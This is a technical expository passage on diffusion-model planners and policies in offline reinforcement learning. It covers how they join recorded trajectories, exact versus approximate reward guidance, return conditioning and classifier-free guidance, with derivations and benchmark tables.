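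In images, the errors were more frequent. Aithal and colleagues made pictures with three columns, which could hold a triangle, a square and a pentagon respectively. No training picture contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated pictures did. They attribute this to interpolation in the network's internal representation. Their evidence is a two-dimensional map of that representation, in which pictures with two squares lie between pictures with one square at the top and pictures with one at the bottom. This is weaker than the evidence from the true score, and Kamb and Ganguli's theory might also explain the errors.

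### New combinations of recorded parts

Kamb and Ganguli start from two properties of convolutional networks, the usual architecture for images. A network is local if its prediction for a pixel depends only on a small patch around that pixel, and shift-equivariant if it applies the same rule at every position. A network with either property cannot reach the perfect fit, which requires comparing whole images.

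They then worked out the best estimate a network with these limits could make. It resembles the weighted average above, except that each pixel has its own weights, based on how well the patch around it matches patches from anywhere in the training images. Distant pixels can therefore come from different training images, and the result is a mosaic of patches from those images.

The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A perfect model generates only those two. A model that uses patches of three by three pixels can also generate any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its own patch, and there are a huge number of these patterns.

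The theory predicts individual images well. When its formula and a trained network started from the same noise, they produced nearly the same image, with a median $r^2$ of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-matching architecture on each of four simple datasets (1 would be perfect agreement). The median fell to 0.77 for a network with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image. The formula for perfect memorisation reached only 0.48 on the same images, so locality still explains a good deal of what the attention network produces.

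The formula also reproduced the networks' errors, such as trousers with three legs and shirts with three arms. In the late stages of denoising, the networks used patches less than about five pixels wide, so a leg could start to form in one part of the picture regardless of how many legs there already were. The repeated shapes in Aithal and colleagues' pictures might have the same cause.

Later work suggests that locality only partly explains how diffusion models generalize. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* tests whether models can generate scenes with more objects than any training image contained. They could in some settings but not in others, so models do not always learn how the parts of a scene combine.

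The same reasoning applies to a plan if time steps replace pixels. Anna's trips from A to B and Ben's from C to D share a crossroads. A planner that perfectly fits these recordings reproduces only those trips. A local planner matches each short stretch of a half-finished plan to short stretches of the recordings, and Anna's and Ben's stretches look alike at the crossroads, so the plan can start on Anna's route and finish on Ben's. This gives a valid new route from A to D.

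Now suppose the two roads never meet, but run side by side for a while with a thin wall between them. If the network blurs the roads together, a plan can start on one and finish on the other by going through the wall. The recordings don't include the wall. They contain no trips that cross between the roads, but that would also be true if drivers could have crossed and never did. The only evidence for telling these cases apart is how far apart the recorded pieces are and how much data surrounds the gap. Valid shortcuts and impossible ones thus come from the same failure to reproduce whole recordings. In their paper on manifold-aware planning, Lee and Choi attribute most impossible plans to reward guidance, but also note that random sampling carries this risk by itself.

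### How well diffusion planners join recorded pieces

Standard diffusion planners combine parts of recorded trajectories less readily than the theory of local networks might suggest. Clark and Shkurti (2025), in *What Do You Need for Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Planning?*, tested these planners in a maze and on several robot-arm tasks, mostly with 50 to 1,000 recorded trajectories per task. They counted a result as new only if it combined parts of at least two recordings. In the maze, for example, they listed the junctions each run visited and counted the run as memorised if a single recorded route contained all of them.

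The two most common architectures, a convolutional U-Net and a transformer, both had high memorisation rates across these tasks. The measure may overstate copying, because a run that hits an obstacle early also counts as memorised if the few junctions it reached lie on one recorded route.

Janner and colleagues had explained Diffuser's ability to join routes by the locality of each denoising step. Clark and Shkurti found, however, that the U-Net Diffuser uses can draw on the whole plan at once and is not shift-equivariant. They built a simpler convolutional network, Eq-Net, which has both properties, and it produced more varied trajectories than the other architectures. Locality mattered more than shift equivariance, but good results needed both. Other changes had similar effects:

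- Replanning often, with short plans, limits how much of the past and future can influence each state.
- Shifting training trajectories in time teaches the network to use a skill at any point in a plan.
- Adding training data made the networks more local without any change to the architecture.

CompDiffuser, the method in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025), instead joins pieces explicitly. It divides a long plan into overlapping chunks and denoises them together, so each chunk can adapt to its neighbours. In the largest maze, it joined nine chunks into one plan and found several routes between similar endpoints.

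*State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners* (Lee and Choi, 2025) instead joins the recordings before training. Its method, SCoTS, takes a recorded segment, looks for others that begin near its end, appends one and repeats. It measures nearness by the estimated number of steps between two states, since two points on opposite sides of a wall can be close in space but many steps apart. A diffusion model then smooths each transition, and a planner trains on the longer trajectories.

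The comparison used OGBench, a more recent set of simulated tasks than D4RL. PointMaze moves a point through a maze, while AntMaze uses a four-legged robot. Each recording covers at most four maze cells, and reaching the goal can require up to eight segments. Hierarchical Diffuser, which plans coarsely and then fills in details, represents planners without a special method for joining segments. The table gives the percentage of episodes that reached the goal, averaged over five training runs with 50 episodes per task.

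| Maze | Hierarchical Diffuser | CompDiffuser | SCoTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, medium | 24 | 100 | 100 |
| PointMaze, large | 17 | 100 | 100 |
| PointMaze, giant | 0 | 68 | 100 |
| AntMaze, medium | 71 | 96 | 97 |
| AntMaze, large | 36 | 86 | 93 |
| AntMaze, giant | 0 | 65 | 87 |

The differences are too large to be due to chance. They show that a diffusion planner can solve tasks far longer than any recording, but only with help. They don't show how often the plans were feasible, because success means only that the robot arrived. A controller may reach the goal despite an infeasible plan, such as one that cuts a corner, and a robot may fall over while following a feasible one. SCoTS also changes what counts as the data, because its planner learns to imitate partly synthetic trajectories, including any impossible joins in them.

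Long plans are difficult partly because every join must work. If each of a plan's seven joins independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole plan succeeds only about 70% of the time. *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (Sun, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) studied how joins fail in a setting much like the two-point dataset. A valid plan had to stay near +1 or near −1 all the way between its fixed ends, and each training chunk covered only three consecutive values. CompDiffuser worked well for short plans, but many plans three times as long jumped from one side to the other, although each chunk had good examples of both sides.

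Sun and colleagues trace this to how CompDiffuser combines its chunks. Where two chunks overlap, the method averages their predictions or lets one overwrite the other. It doesn't account for how a chunk's interior would change if its ends moved, so the combined denoising direction is generally not the score of any distribution over whole plans. Their method computes a single total for how inconsistent a plan's chunks are, and follows the gradient that reduces it. This adds the missing influence of each chunk's interior on its ends. The new method kept long plans on one side much more reliably and achieved the best success rates on a range of OGBench joining tasks. It makes the chunks consistent with one another, but the plan could still run into a wall that doesn't show up in the recordings.

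### Fixing the start and the goal

These planners are conditioned even without reward guidance. Diffuser fixes the first state of its plan, and in mazes also the goal, by overwriting those states. Without this conditioning, a plan could start anywhere in the maze.

Fixing both ends of a plan can require a path that the dataset doesn't contain, even if the dataset covers each end well. Anna's recordings include A and Ben's include D, but no recording runs from A to D. A perfect model of these two trips couldn't produce a plan from A to D, since neither trip satisfies both conditions. Any plan the network does produce therefore depends entirely on how it generalises.

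Duan (2025), in *Toward Fast and Generalizable Decision-Making with Diffusion Models*, shows examples from the D4RL mazes in which a planner drew valid routes for start and goal pairs from its training set but failed for new pairs. A second planner, which also received three waypoints along the route, drew valid routes for new combinations of waypoints. The evidence is pictures, without success rates.

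Whether a planner can connect a new start and goal also depends on how it receives them. *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models* (2025) compares a transformer that has access to the start and goal at every time step with a U-Net that receives them only as overwritten end states. The transformer failed on new pairs, while the U-Net connected them by joining pieces of recorded trajectories. The proposed explanation is that a network with access to the start and goal at every step learns to reproduce the whole recording that had those ends. Clark and Shkurti likewise found that overwriting states could steer Eq-Net to goals in tasks absent from its training data.

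Duan's waypoints instead helped by giving the planner part of the solution. To use this method in a new building, someone would first need to know three points on a route that avoids the walls.

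## Steering by the gradient of a learned reward

Diffuser and many later methods steer each denoising step with the gradient of a learned reward. With an ideal sampler, this guidance can never take a sample outside the data. Actual samplers use an approximate score, an approximate guidance term and a limited number of steps, and it takes care to work out which of these can put a sample where there are no data.

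### Why ideal guidance preserves support

Let $p(x_0)$ be the density of the data and $J(x_0)$ the predicted return of a trajectory. Guidance aims to sample from the reward-tilted distribution

$$p^*(x_0) = \frac{p(x_0)\,e^{J(x_0)}}{Z},$$

where the constant $Z$ makes the total probability 1. In a diffusion policy, $x_0$ is an action and $Q(s,a)/\eta$ replaces $J$, which gives the KL-constrained policy described earlier.

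As with that policy, the factor $e^J$ is always positive and finite, so tilting leaves the support unchanged. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) notes that two distributions have the same support if they give zero probability to exactly the same sets. This holds regardless of the quality of $J$, so even if a critic assigned an enormous return to a plan that goes through a wall, the plan would still have probability zero.

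The density of recorded trajectories can also be multiplied by something other than a return. In *Policy-Guided Diffusion*, Jackson, Matthews and colleagues (2024) multiply it by the probability that a new policy would take each action, and use the product to generate synthetic training trajectories. They hypothesise that the density of the recorded trajectories keeps the synthetic ones close to the support of the data.

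The argument applies only to regions where the model's probability is exactly zero, and a trained diffusion model gives every region some probability. In the earlier two-point example, a slightly smoothed network put about one sample in 1,300 between steering left and steering right. If a critic rates those samples 5 units higher than the rest, exact guidance multiplies their odds by $e^5 \approx 148$, and about 10% of samples then fall in the gap. The sampler is working correctly, since this is the correct tilted version of the distribution the network learned.

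To sample from $p^*$, the sampler needs the exact score of the noised data, the exact guidance term at every noise level, and small enough steps.

### The exact guidance term

A sampler for $p^*$ has to follow the score of the noised version of $p^*$. Write $q(x_k \mid x_0)$ for the density of the noisy sample $x_k$ given the clean trajectory. Then the noised version is

$$p^*_k(x_k) = \frac{1}{Z}\int q(x_k \mid x_0)\,p(x_0)\,e^{J(x_0)}\,dx_0 .$$

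By Bayes' rule, $q(x_k \mid x_0)\,p(x_0) = p_k(x_k)\,p(x_0 \mid x_k)$, where $p_k$ is the density of the noised data. Since $p_k(x_k)$ does not depend on $x_0$, it comes out of the integral:

$$p^*_k(x_k) = \frac{1}{Z}\;p_k(x_k)\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{J(x_0)} \mid x_k\big].$$

Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

$$\nabla \log p^*_k(x_k) = \nabla \log p_k(x_k) + \nabla \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{J(x_0)} \mid x_k\big].$$

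The last term is the exact guidance. *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) derived it and showed that the guided samplers then in use did not follow it. (This is a different team from the one that compared 6,000 diffusion models.) The expectation covers every clean trajectory that could have produced $x_k$. When $x_k$ is almost pure noise, it could have come from any clean trajectory, so the expectation barely depends on $x_k$ and the guidance is close to zero. A guided sampler can therefore start from the same noise as an unguided one.

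The exact term can also be written as

$$\nabla \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{J(x_0)} \mid x_k\big] = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}}{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\big(\hat{x}_0^{*} - \hat{x}_0\big),$$

where $\hat{x}_0$ is the usual clean estimate, an average over possible clean trajectories, and $\hat{x}_0^{*}$ is the same average with each trajectory weighted by $e^J$. So exact guidance moves the estimate from one average of real trajectories to another.

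### What planners use instead

Diffuser trains its guide, a network, to predict the return of the clean trajectory from the noisy one, using squared error as the loss. The prediction that minimizes this error is the average $\mathbb{E}[J(x_0) \mid x_k]$, so the sampler follows the gradient of that average. The exact guidance term is instead the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{J(x_0)} \mid x_k]$, which gives more weight to rare trajectories with high returns.

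Suppose a noisy sample will resolve to one of two clean trajectories. One has $J = 4$ and probability $p$, and the other has $J = 0$. The regression guide is the gradient of $4p$, which is $4\nabla p$. The exact guide is the gradient of $\log(1 - p + p\,e^4) = \log(1 + 53.6p)$, which is

$$\frac{53.6}{1+53.6\,p}\,\nabla p .$$

| Probability $p$ of the better trajectory | Exact factor | Regression factor |
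|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14.6 | 4 |
| 0.23 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 4 |
| close to 1 | 1.0 | 4 |

Both guides push in the same direction, but a sample heading toward a rare good trajectory is pushed too weakly early on, when its outcome is still undecided, and too strongly later, when its outcome is nearly decided.

For a sampler that takes very small steps with fresh noise, one can calculate the effect on the finished samples. Without guidance, $p$ moves up and down at random, with no trend, until it reaches 0 or 1. If time is measured so that these movements have a variance of 1 per unit of time, guidance adds an upward trend equal to the factor in the table. Writing $G(p)$ for $4p$ or for $\log(1+53.6p)$, the chance of ending at the better trajectory from a starting value $p_0$ is

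$$\frac{\int_0^{p_0} e^{-2G(u)}\,du}{\int_0^{1} e^{-2G(u)}\,du}.$$

| Share of the better trajectory in the data | Share under exact guidance | Share under the regression guide |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 8% |
| 5% | 74% | 33% |
| 20% | 93% | 80% |
| 50% | 98% | 98% |

The regression guide produces rare good trajectories much less often than it should. At 50%, its early and late errors happen to cancel. In every row, it produces only the two trajectories in the dataset, so the approximation affects only their proportions here.

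Other methods replace the exact term with cruder approximations:

| Function whose gradient guides the sample | What it computes |
|---|---|
| $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{J(x_0)} \mid x_k]$ | The exact term |
| $\mathbb{E}[J(x_0) \mid x_k]$ | The average return of the possible clean trajectories, as in Diffuser |
| $J(\hat{x}_0)$ | The return of the average clean trajectory |
| $J(x_k)$ | The return of the noisy sample, treated as if it were clean |

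Evaluating $J(\hat{x}_0)$ requires no extra training. But in the obstacle example, the average action at high noise is to drive straight ahead, so the guide depends on the critic's value for an action nobody took. Lu and colleagues found this approximation clearly worse than the regression guide, both in two-dimensional examples and in offline reinforcement learning.

Using $J(x_k)$ means applying the critic to noisy actions, although it has learned only from clean ones. *Diffusion Actor-Critic* derives its guidance for clean actions and then assumes that the same formula holds for noisy ones, which is accurate only when the noise is small. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, call the gradient at noisy actions the "OOD gradient". They tested it on a one-dimensional problem with three clusters of actions and a value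 that fell with distance from the best action. The OOD gradient led to a worse action at all three guidance strengths. The value function was known exactly, so the failure came entirely from applying it to noisy actions.

Zhou and colleagues' own method, Q-Guided Flow, estimates the clean action in a single long step, takes the critic's gradient there, and applies that gradient to the noisy action. This is close to using $J(\hat{x}_0)$, except that it ignores how the estimate changes with the noisy action. The one-step estimate gave better results than running the full denoising process, which they attribute to the estimate being less tied to the dataset's distribution. If they are right, a method can raise its return partly by following the data less closely, so a better benchmark score does not show that a guide is more exact.

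### Learning the exact term

Contrastive energy prediction, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, trains a network $f(x_k, k)$ whose gradient should match the exact guidance. Each training step takes $n$ clean samples from the data and adds noise of the same level to all of them. Each sample then gets a label based on its clean return,

$$\frac{e^{J(x_0^{(i)})}}{\sum_{j} e^{J(x_0^{(j)})}},$$

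and the network has to reproduce these labels from the noisy samples alone, using $e^{f}$ in place of $e^{J}$. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of numbers. With two samples whose returns are 0 and 4, for instance, the labels are 1.8% and 98.2%.

This works because many clean samples can lead to nearly the same noisy one. The network can't distinguish them, so it minimizes its loss by fitting the average of their labels, which are proportional to $e^J$. In the earlier example with $p = 0.05$, regression learns the average return, 0.2, while the contrastive network learns $\log \mathbb{E}[e^J] = 1.3$, up to a constant that doesn't affect the gradient.

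Lu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and network capacity, the optimal network gives exact guidance for a version of the loss without the denominator in the label. That version can be numerically unstable because $e^J$ may be huge for a few samples, so in practice they normalise the labels as above. This introduces a bias that shrinks as $n$ grows. Any such method has difficulty with rare good actions. If a good action makes up 1% of the data and $n$ is 16, 85% of the batches don't contain it.

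The method needs several actions for the same state, but an offline robot dataset usually has only one. Lu and colleagues therefore first train a diffusion model to imitate the behaviour policy, then generate a set of actions from it for every recorded state. They use these actions both for the comparison and to train the critic. This keeps the critic's training close to recorded behaviour, but the guidance is then at best exact for the imitation model's actions, including any stray ones.

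The resulting policy averaged 78.3 in AntMaze and 86.6 on the D4RL running and hopping tasks, compared with 75.3 for Diffuser on the running and hopping tasks. Diffuser also differs in generating whole plans, so the guide may not explain the whole gap. Lu and colleagues compared the guides more directly and found that contrastive training beat regression, most clearly on two-dimensional examples with strong guidance. These results suggest that the approximation in the usual guide lowers return by a fair amount. They don't measure how often either guide leads to actions outside the data.

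### An inexact guide can still stay on the data

The two-trajectory example illustrates a more general result. Pidstrigach (2022) proved in *Score-Based Generative Models Detect Manifolds* that if a sampler takes infinitely small steps and the error in its score always stays below some fixed bound, its samples have the same support as they would with the exact score, and only their frequencies change. An error in the guidance term is an error in the score of $p^*$, so a bounded guidance error cannot by itself take such a sampler off the data.

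Pidstrigach demonstrated this with deliberately wrong scores. In one test, the data lay on a circle, and the sampler had a poor starting distribution and a constant downward push. The samples still lay on the circle but crowded towards one side. When the data were nine points on the circle, the sampler produced only those nine points, in the wrong proportions. In a similar test with 50,000 small photographs, adding a constant to every component of the exact score produced mostly white pictures, but each was nearly identical to a training picture.

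These samplers stay on the data because the score's pull towards the data grows without limit as the noise approaches zero. Take a single data point and noise with standard deviation $s$, again ignoring the shrinking. At a distance $r$ from the point, the pull is $r/s^2$, so a constant push of strength $e$ balances it at $r = e\,s^2$. For a push of 4, that distance is 1 when $s = 0.5$, 0.04 when $s = 0.1$, and 0.0004 when $s = 0.01$. *When Scores Learn Geometry* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that a model can recover the surface containing the data with a much less accurate score than it needs to recover the distribution on that surface.

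Real samplers take a finite number of steps, which matters most at the end. Suppose the last step starts at $s = 0.3$. The score moves the sample to its clean estimate, and a push of 4 moves it a further $4 \times 0.09 = 0.36$, with no later step to pull it back. With the 1,000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues, the same push would shift it by only about 0.0004. Lu and colleagues list 100 steps for Diffuser and use 15 for their own method. In this example, correct guidance would do no harm even with few steps, because there is only one possible trajectory, so reweighting changes nothing and the guidance fades to zero, whereas the gradient of a critic applied directly to the sample does not fade.

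Errors can also grow without bound as the noise vanishes. A diffusion network usually predicts noise instead of the score, so the critic's gradient must be multiplied by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}$ before it is added to the network's output. Without this factor, the gradient's effect on the score grows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}$, which is too fast for Pidstrigach's theorem to apply. *Diffusion Actor-Critic* compares guidance with and without the factor on two-dimensional examples. With it, the policy found high-reward actions while staying within the recorded clusters.

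Finally, we can conclude little about a trained network from the theorem. For an image model, Pidstrigach found that the difference between the learned score and the perfect-fit score grew very large as the noise vanished. Some growth is necessary, since otherwise the model could only reproduce its training images. A network might still preserve the support of the behaviour policy if its error relative to that policy's score stays bounded. Nobody can check this on a real dataset, because the policy's score is unknown.

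### Does the guidance error grow with dimension?

Lee and Choi argue that inexact guidance is a serious problem for planners because the error grows with the size of the plan. Let $d$ be the number of values in a plan, such as 448 for 32 steps of Hopper. They define the guidance gap as the distance between the exact guide and the regression guide, and state that for any $J$ that isn't constant, there is a noisy plan $x_k$ for which

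$$\left\lVert \nabla \log \mathbb{E}[e^{J} \mid x_k] - \nabla\, \mathbb{E}[J \mid x_k] \right\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{c\,\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}},$$

where $c$ is positive and doesn't depend on $d$. They conclude that long plans and high-dimensional robots suffer most from manifold deviation, the drift of a half-finished plan away from the thin region around which noised data lie.

Even if the bound were correct, it would be weak evidence for that conclusion, because it would show only that at least one bad noisy plan exists, and a sampler might never come near that plan. Predicting failures in practice would require a bound on the gap at typical samples.

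However, the bound is false as stated. The proof assumes that the possible clean plans form a Gaussian of fixed width centred on the rescaled noisy plan. If $J$ is linear, with $J(x_0) = w \cdot x_0$, then $\log \mathbb{E}[e^J]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[J]$ plus half the variance of $J$, and this variance is the same for every noisy plan. The gap between the two gradients is therefore zero in any number of dimensions.

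The mistake lies in how the proof uses the noise $\epsilon$. It writes the gap as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}}\,\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[\delta\,\epsilon] \big\rVert, \qquad \delta = \frac{e^{J}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{J}]} - J .$$

It then argues that $\delta$ has a positive mean, that $\epsilon$ has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, and that one can choose a noisy plan for which the two line up. The mean of $\delta$ is $1 - \mathbb{E}[J]$, which is negative whenever the expected return exceeds 1. This doesn't matter much, because $\epsilon$ averages to zero, so adding a constant to $\delta$ leaves the gap unchanged. The length of $\epsilon$ is a bigger problem, because $\epsilon$ has a standard deviation of 1 along any single direction, however large $d$ is. So $\lVert \mathbb{E}[\delta\,\epsilon] \rVert$ can't exceed the standard deviation of $\delta$, and the gap can grow with $d$ only if that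 standard deviation grows too. That may well happen for long plans, whose returns add up more rewards, but it depends on the task.

The Gaussian assumption also leaves out the data. A noisy plan could really have come only from plans that the data distribution contains, and most points in a Gaussian ball around it are not feasible plans. With the correct distribution, the regression guide becomes

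$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[J \mid x_k] = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}}{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\mathrm{Cov}(J, x_0 \mid x_k),$$

which, like the exact guide, is a combination of differences between possible clean plans. Lee and Choi assume that clean plans lie on a flat surface. Any difference between two points on a flat surface runs along it, so both guides do too, and so does the gap between them. On their own assumption, then, a perfectly trained regression guide can't push a plan off the surface. Actual sets of feasible plans are curved or have holes, and a plan halfway between two good routes may go through a wall. There the wrong amount of push could do harm if the sampler takes large steps.

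The paper's formula for the guided score also has a minus sign before the guidance term, but the derivation gives a plus. As written, the formula would steer towards low returns. Lu and colleagues have a minus in the corresponding formula because they use an energy, which is the negative of the return. Lee and Choi's sampling procedure adds the gradient, so the error probably didn't affect their experiments.

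### How a drifting sample gets worse

Manifold deviation could still occur even though the bound fails, because learned networks have errors that a perfect guide would not. Both the score network and the regression guide learn only from noised data, which occupy a thin region in high dimensions.

In the Hopper example, feasible plans form a surface of at most 107 dimensions in a 448-dimensional space, which leaves 341 directions that lead off the surface. If the surface were flat, noise would move a plan about $\sqrt{341} \approx 18.5$ noise standard deviations away from it, give or take 0.7. Nearly all the training inputs at a given noise level would therefore lie between about 16.5 and 20.5 standard deviations from the surface. A partly denoised plan at 23 would be unlike any the networks were trained on at that level.

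The exact score would pull such a plan back more strongly than usual, but a learned score may not, because training never penalised its errors there. Suppose an inaccurate reward gradient pushes the plan to 20.5, and the score network removes slightly less noise than it should. At the next step, both networks receive an input at the edge of their training data. The reward gradient and the score network's correction are both less reliable there, and each error moves the next input further from the data.

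The familiar region also narrows as denoising proceeds. A displacement of 0.5 is half a standard deviation when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but five standard deviations once the noise has fallen to 0.1. The score network has to remove a displacement at least as fast as the noise shrinks, or the plan gets further from the familiar region even if the guide adds no new errors. The later an error occurs, the fewer steps remain to correct it.

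This explanation is plausible, but the evidence that reward guidance starts the process is weak. Lee and Choi found many plans that went through maze walls, and fewer when they projected half-finished plans back towards recorded ones. But their planner's task was to connect a given start and goal, which Diffuser can do without any reward gradient. The infeasible plans might have come from the diffusion model itself blending routes, as described earlier. A more direct test would run the same planner from the same starting noise with and without the reward gradient, and count the infeasible plans in each case.

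## Conditioning on high returns and raising the guidance strength

Designers can also steer a diffusion model toward high reward without using a critic's gradient. In return conditioning, the network receives each recorded trajectory's return as an extra input during training, and the designer sets this input to a high value when the system runs. That value may be higher than any return in the data. Designers often strengthen the conditioning with classifier-free guidance, which can push samples even further from the data.

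### Asking for a high return

Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) introduced an early example, Decision Diffuser, in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* It is a planner that generates only states. They rescaled the returns in the dataset to run from 0 to 1 and always conditioned on a return of 1. They also added less fresh noise than usual during denoising, which favours typical samples.

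Ajay and colleagues wrote that their method doesn't face the risk of distribution shift, because it has no Q-function and its training only fits the data. That is true of the training, but conditioning on a return of 1 can still be out-of-distribution, because the recordings with that return may all be from good states. If a walking robot has already begun to fall, there may be no recording with a return of 1 from there.

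When no recorded trajectory has the requested return, there is no correct answer for the network to approximate. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ given a return $R$ is

$$p(\tau \mid R) = \frac{p(\tau)\,p(R \mid \tau)}{p(R)},$$

which becomes 0/0 if $R$ never occurs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this an extrapolation request and notes that the training objective doesn't constrain how the policy responds.

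In practice, such a request may have little effect. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) tested a non-diffusion network on two navigation datasets that required joining pieces of recorded trajectories. When conditioned on a return absent from the data, the policy reproduced the most common recorded behaviour. This worked when that behaviour led towards the goal and failed when most recordings led elsewhere. So conditioning on too high a return can leave a policy well within its data without improving it.

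Conditioning on a high return can work well when that return is within the range of the training data. In *Offline Adaptation of Quadruped Locomotion using Diffusion Models*, O'Mahoney, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion policy on walking and crawling data for a four-legged robot. They conditioned it on a score for how well the robot would track a chosen velocity over the next 50 time steps. When they set this score to the top of its training range, the policy tracked velocities almost as well as a model that received the true velocity commands.

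A designer can cap the requested return at the highest return in the dataset, but *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that no single requested return worked best. On one Walker2d dataset the best was 0.8 times the highest recorded return, and on two others it was the highest recorded return. A global cap is also the same in every state, so it wouldn't help the falling robot.

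*Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models* (2023) sets a target for each state, the highest return that the model estimates it would reach with probability at least $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the target is a return in the top tenth of those estimated for that state. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) also learns a target for each state. Raising the target improved performance at first, but the most extreme setting gave no further gain with one method of estimating the target and could reduce performance with another.

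Conditioning on a return that occurs in the data can still produce a bad policy if outcomes are partly random. Suppose a safe action always returns 6, while a risky one returns 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Every recording with a return of 10 used the risky action, so a policy conditioned on 10 always takes it and averages 1. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes earlier findings of this kind as policies that "count on luck". The policy in this example takes only actions found in its data, so a check for out-of-distribution actions would not reveal the problem.

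### What a higher target costs

*Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) derives how the error grows with the requested reward $a$ in a simplified setting. Each data point has $D$ components, but all the points lie on a flat $d$-dimensional surface and follow a Gaussian distribution there. The reward rises steadily in one direction along the surface, and leaving the surface incurs a penalty. (The paper's formula adds the penalty term to the reward, but its discussion treats the term as a loss.) The method learns the reward from a small labelled dataset, uses the learned reward to label $n_1$ further examples, and trains a conditional diffusion model on those examples.

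The gap between the requested reward and the average true reward of the samples is at most the sum of three errors:

| Error | Cause | Effect of a higher target |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning | The learned reward is less accurate away from the labelled examples | Grows |
| On-support | The diffusion model generates the wrong distribution along the surface | The bound grows in proportion to $a$ up to about $a = d$, then to $a^2$ |
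| Off-support | Samples leave the surface and incur the penalty | Samples can lie further off the surface |

The on-support growth rates come from a special case in which the spread of the data along the surface is known. In that case, doubling an already large target quadruples the bound. With more data, the bound shrinks as $n_1^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as many examples.

In a simulation with $D = 64$ and $d = 16$, the average true reward at first rose almost in line with the target. As the target increased further, the reward fell and the samples moved off the surface. Yuan and colleagues also steered an image generator towards higher values of a learned reward. The predicted reward kept rising with the target, but the gap between the predicted and true rewards also grew.

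These experiments support the general prediction that asking for higher returns eventually makes results worse. But the theory counts a sample as "on-support" if it lies anywhere on a flat surface, however far it is from the data, and such a surface has no walls or holes. In a maze, many of a model's harmful errors could therefore still count as on-support.

### Classifier-free guidance

Conditioning on success can be too weak on its own. Suppose two actions are equally common in the data, and one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%. The better action makes up only 54.5% of the successful recordings, so a policy conditioned on success would barely improve. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* identifies this excessive caution as the typical failure when actions have little influence on success. Weighting each action by the fifth power of its success rate would raise the better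 action's share to 71%.

Classifier-free guidance tries to bring about this kind of sharpening in a diffusion model. During training, the network sometimes receives a dummy value $\varnothing$ in place of the condition $y$, so it learns to predict noise both with and without the condition. The sampler then uses

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_k, \varnothing, k) + \omega\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_k, y, k) - \epsilon_\theta(x_k, \varnothing, k)\big].$$

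At a guidance strength of $\omega = 0$, the condition has no effect. A strength of $\omega = 1$ gives the ordinary conditional model, and higher values extrapolate beyond it. If we write $\omega = 1 + w$, then $w$ measures the amount of extrapolation.

Suppose the unconditional data follow $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and the conditional data follow $\mathcal{N}(1,1)$. At noise level $k$, the two scores are $-x$ and $-(x - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k})$, so the guided score is

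$$-x + (1+w)\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}.$$

This is the score of noised data from $\mathcal{N}(1+w,\,1)$, so the samples centre on $1 + w$ even though the scores and sampler contain no error. With $w = 4$, a typical sample lies at 5, four standard deviations above the conditional mean. About one in 32,000 conditional data points lies above 5, compared with about one in 3.5 million unconditional points.

The example exaggerates somewhat, because it requires $p(y \mid x)$ to grow without limit as $x$ increases. The probability of a real label can't exceed 1, so it would eventually level off. But a network may continue the upward trend beyond its data.

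O'Mahoney and colleagues say that a higher guidance strength gives up some consistency with the robot's dynamics to satisfy the condition. Finding a good compromise takes tuning. Lu and colleagues point out that with return conditioning and classifier-free guidance, a designer must set both a guidance strength and a target return, whereas selecting among unguided samples requires neither.

### What strong guidance does to the support

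Designers often justify classifier-free guidance as a way to sample from the distribution proportional to $p(x_0)\,p(y \mid x_0)^\omega$. This is a reward tilt with $J = \omega \log p(y \mid x_0)$, so the exact guidance term follows from the earlier derivation. The sampler uses a different one:

$$\underbrace{\nabla \log \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \mid x_0)^\omega \mid x_k\big]}_{\text{exact}} \qquad \underbrace{\omega\,\nabla \log \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \mid x_0) \mid x_k\big]}_{\text{classifier-free guidance}}$$

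The two agree when $\omega = 1$ and in the Gaussian example, but not in general. The difference is greatest when the sample fully determines the label, for example when every action is either good or bad. Then $p(y \mid x_0)$ is 0 or 1, so raising it to a positive power changes nothing, and the intended distribution is the same for every positive $\omega$. The sampler's guidance term still grows with $\omega$.

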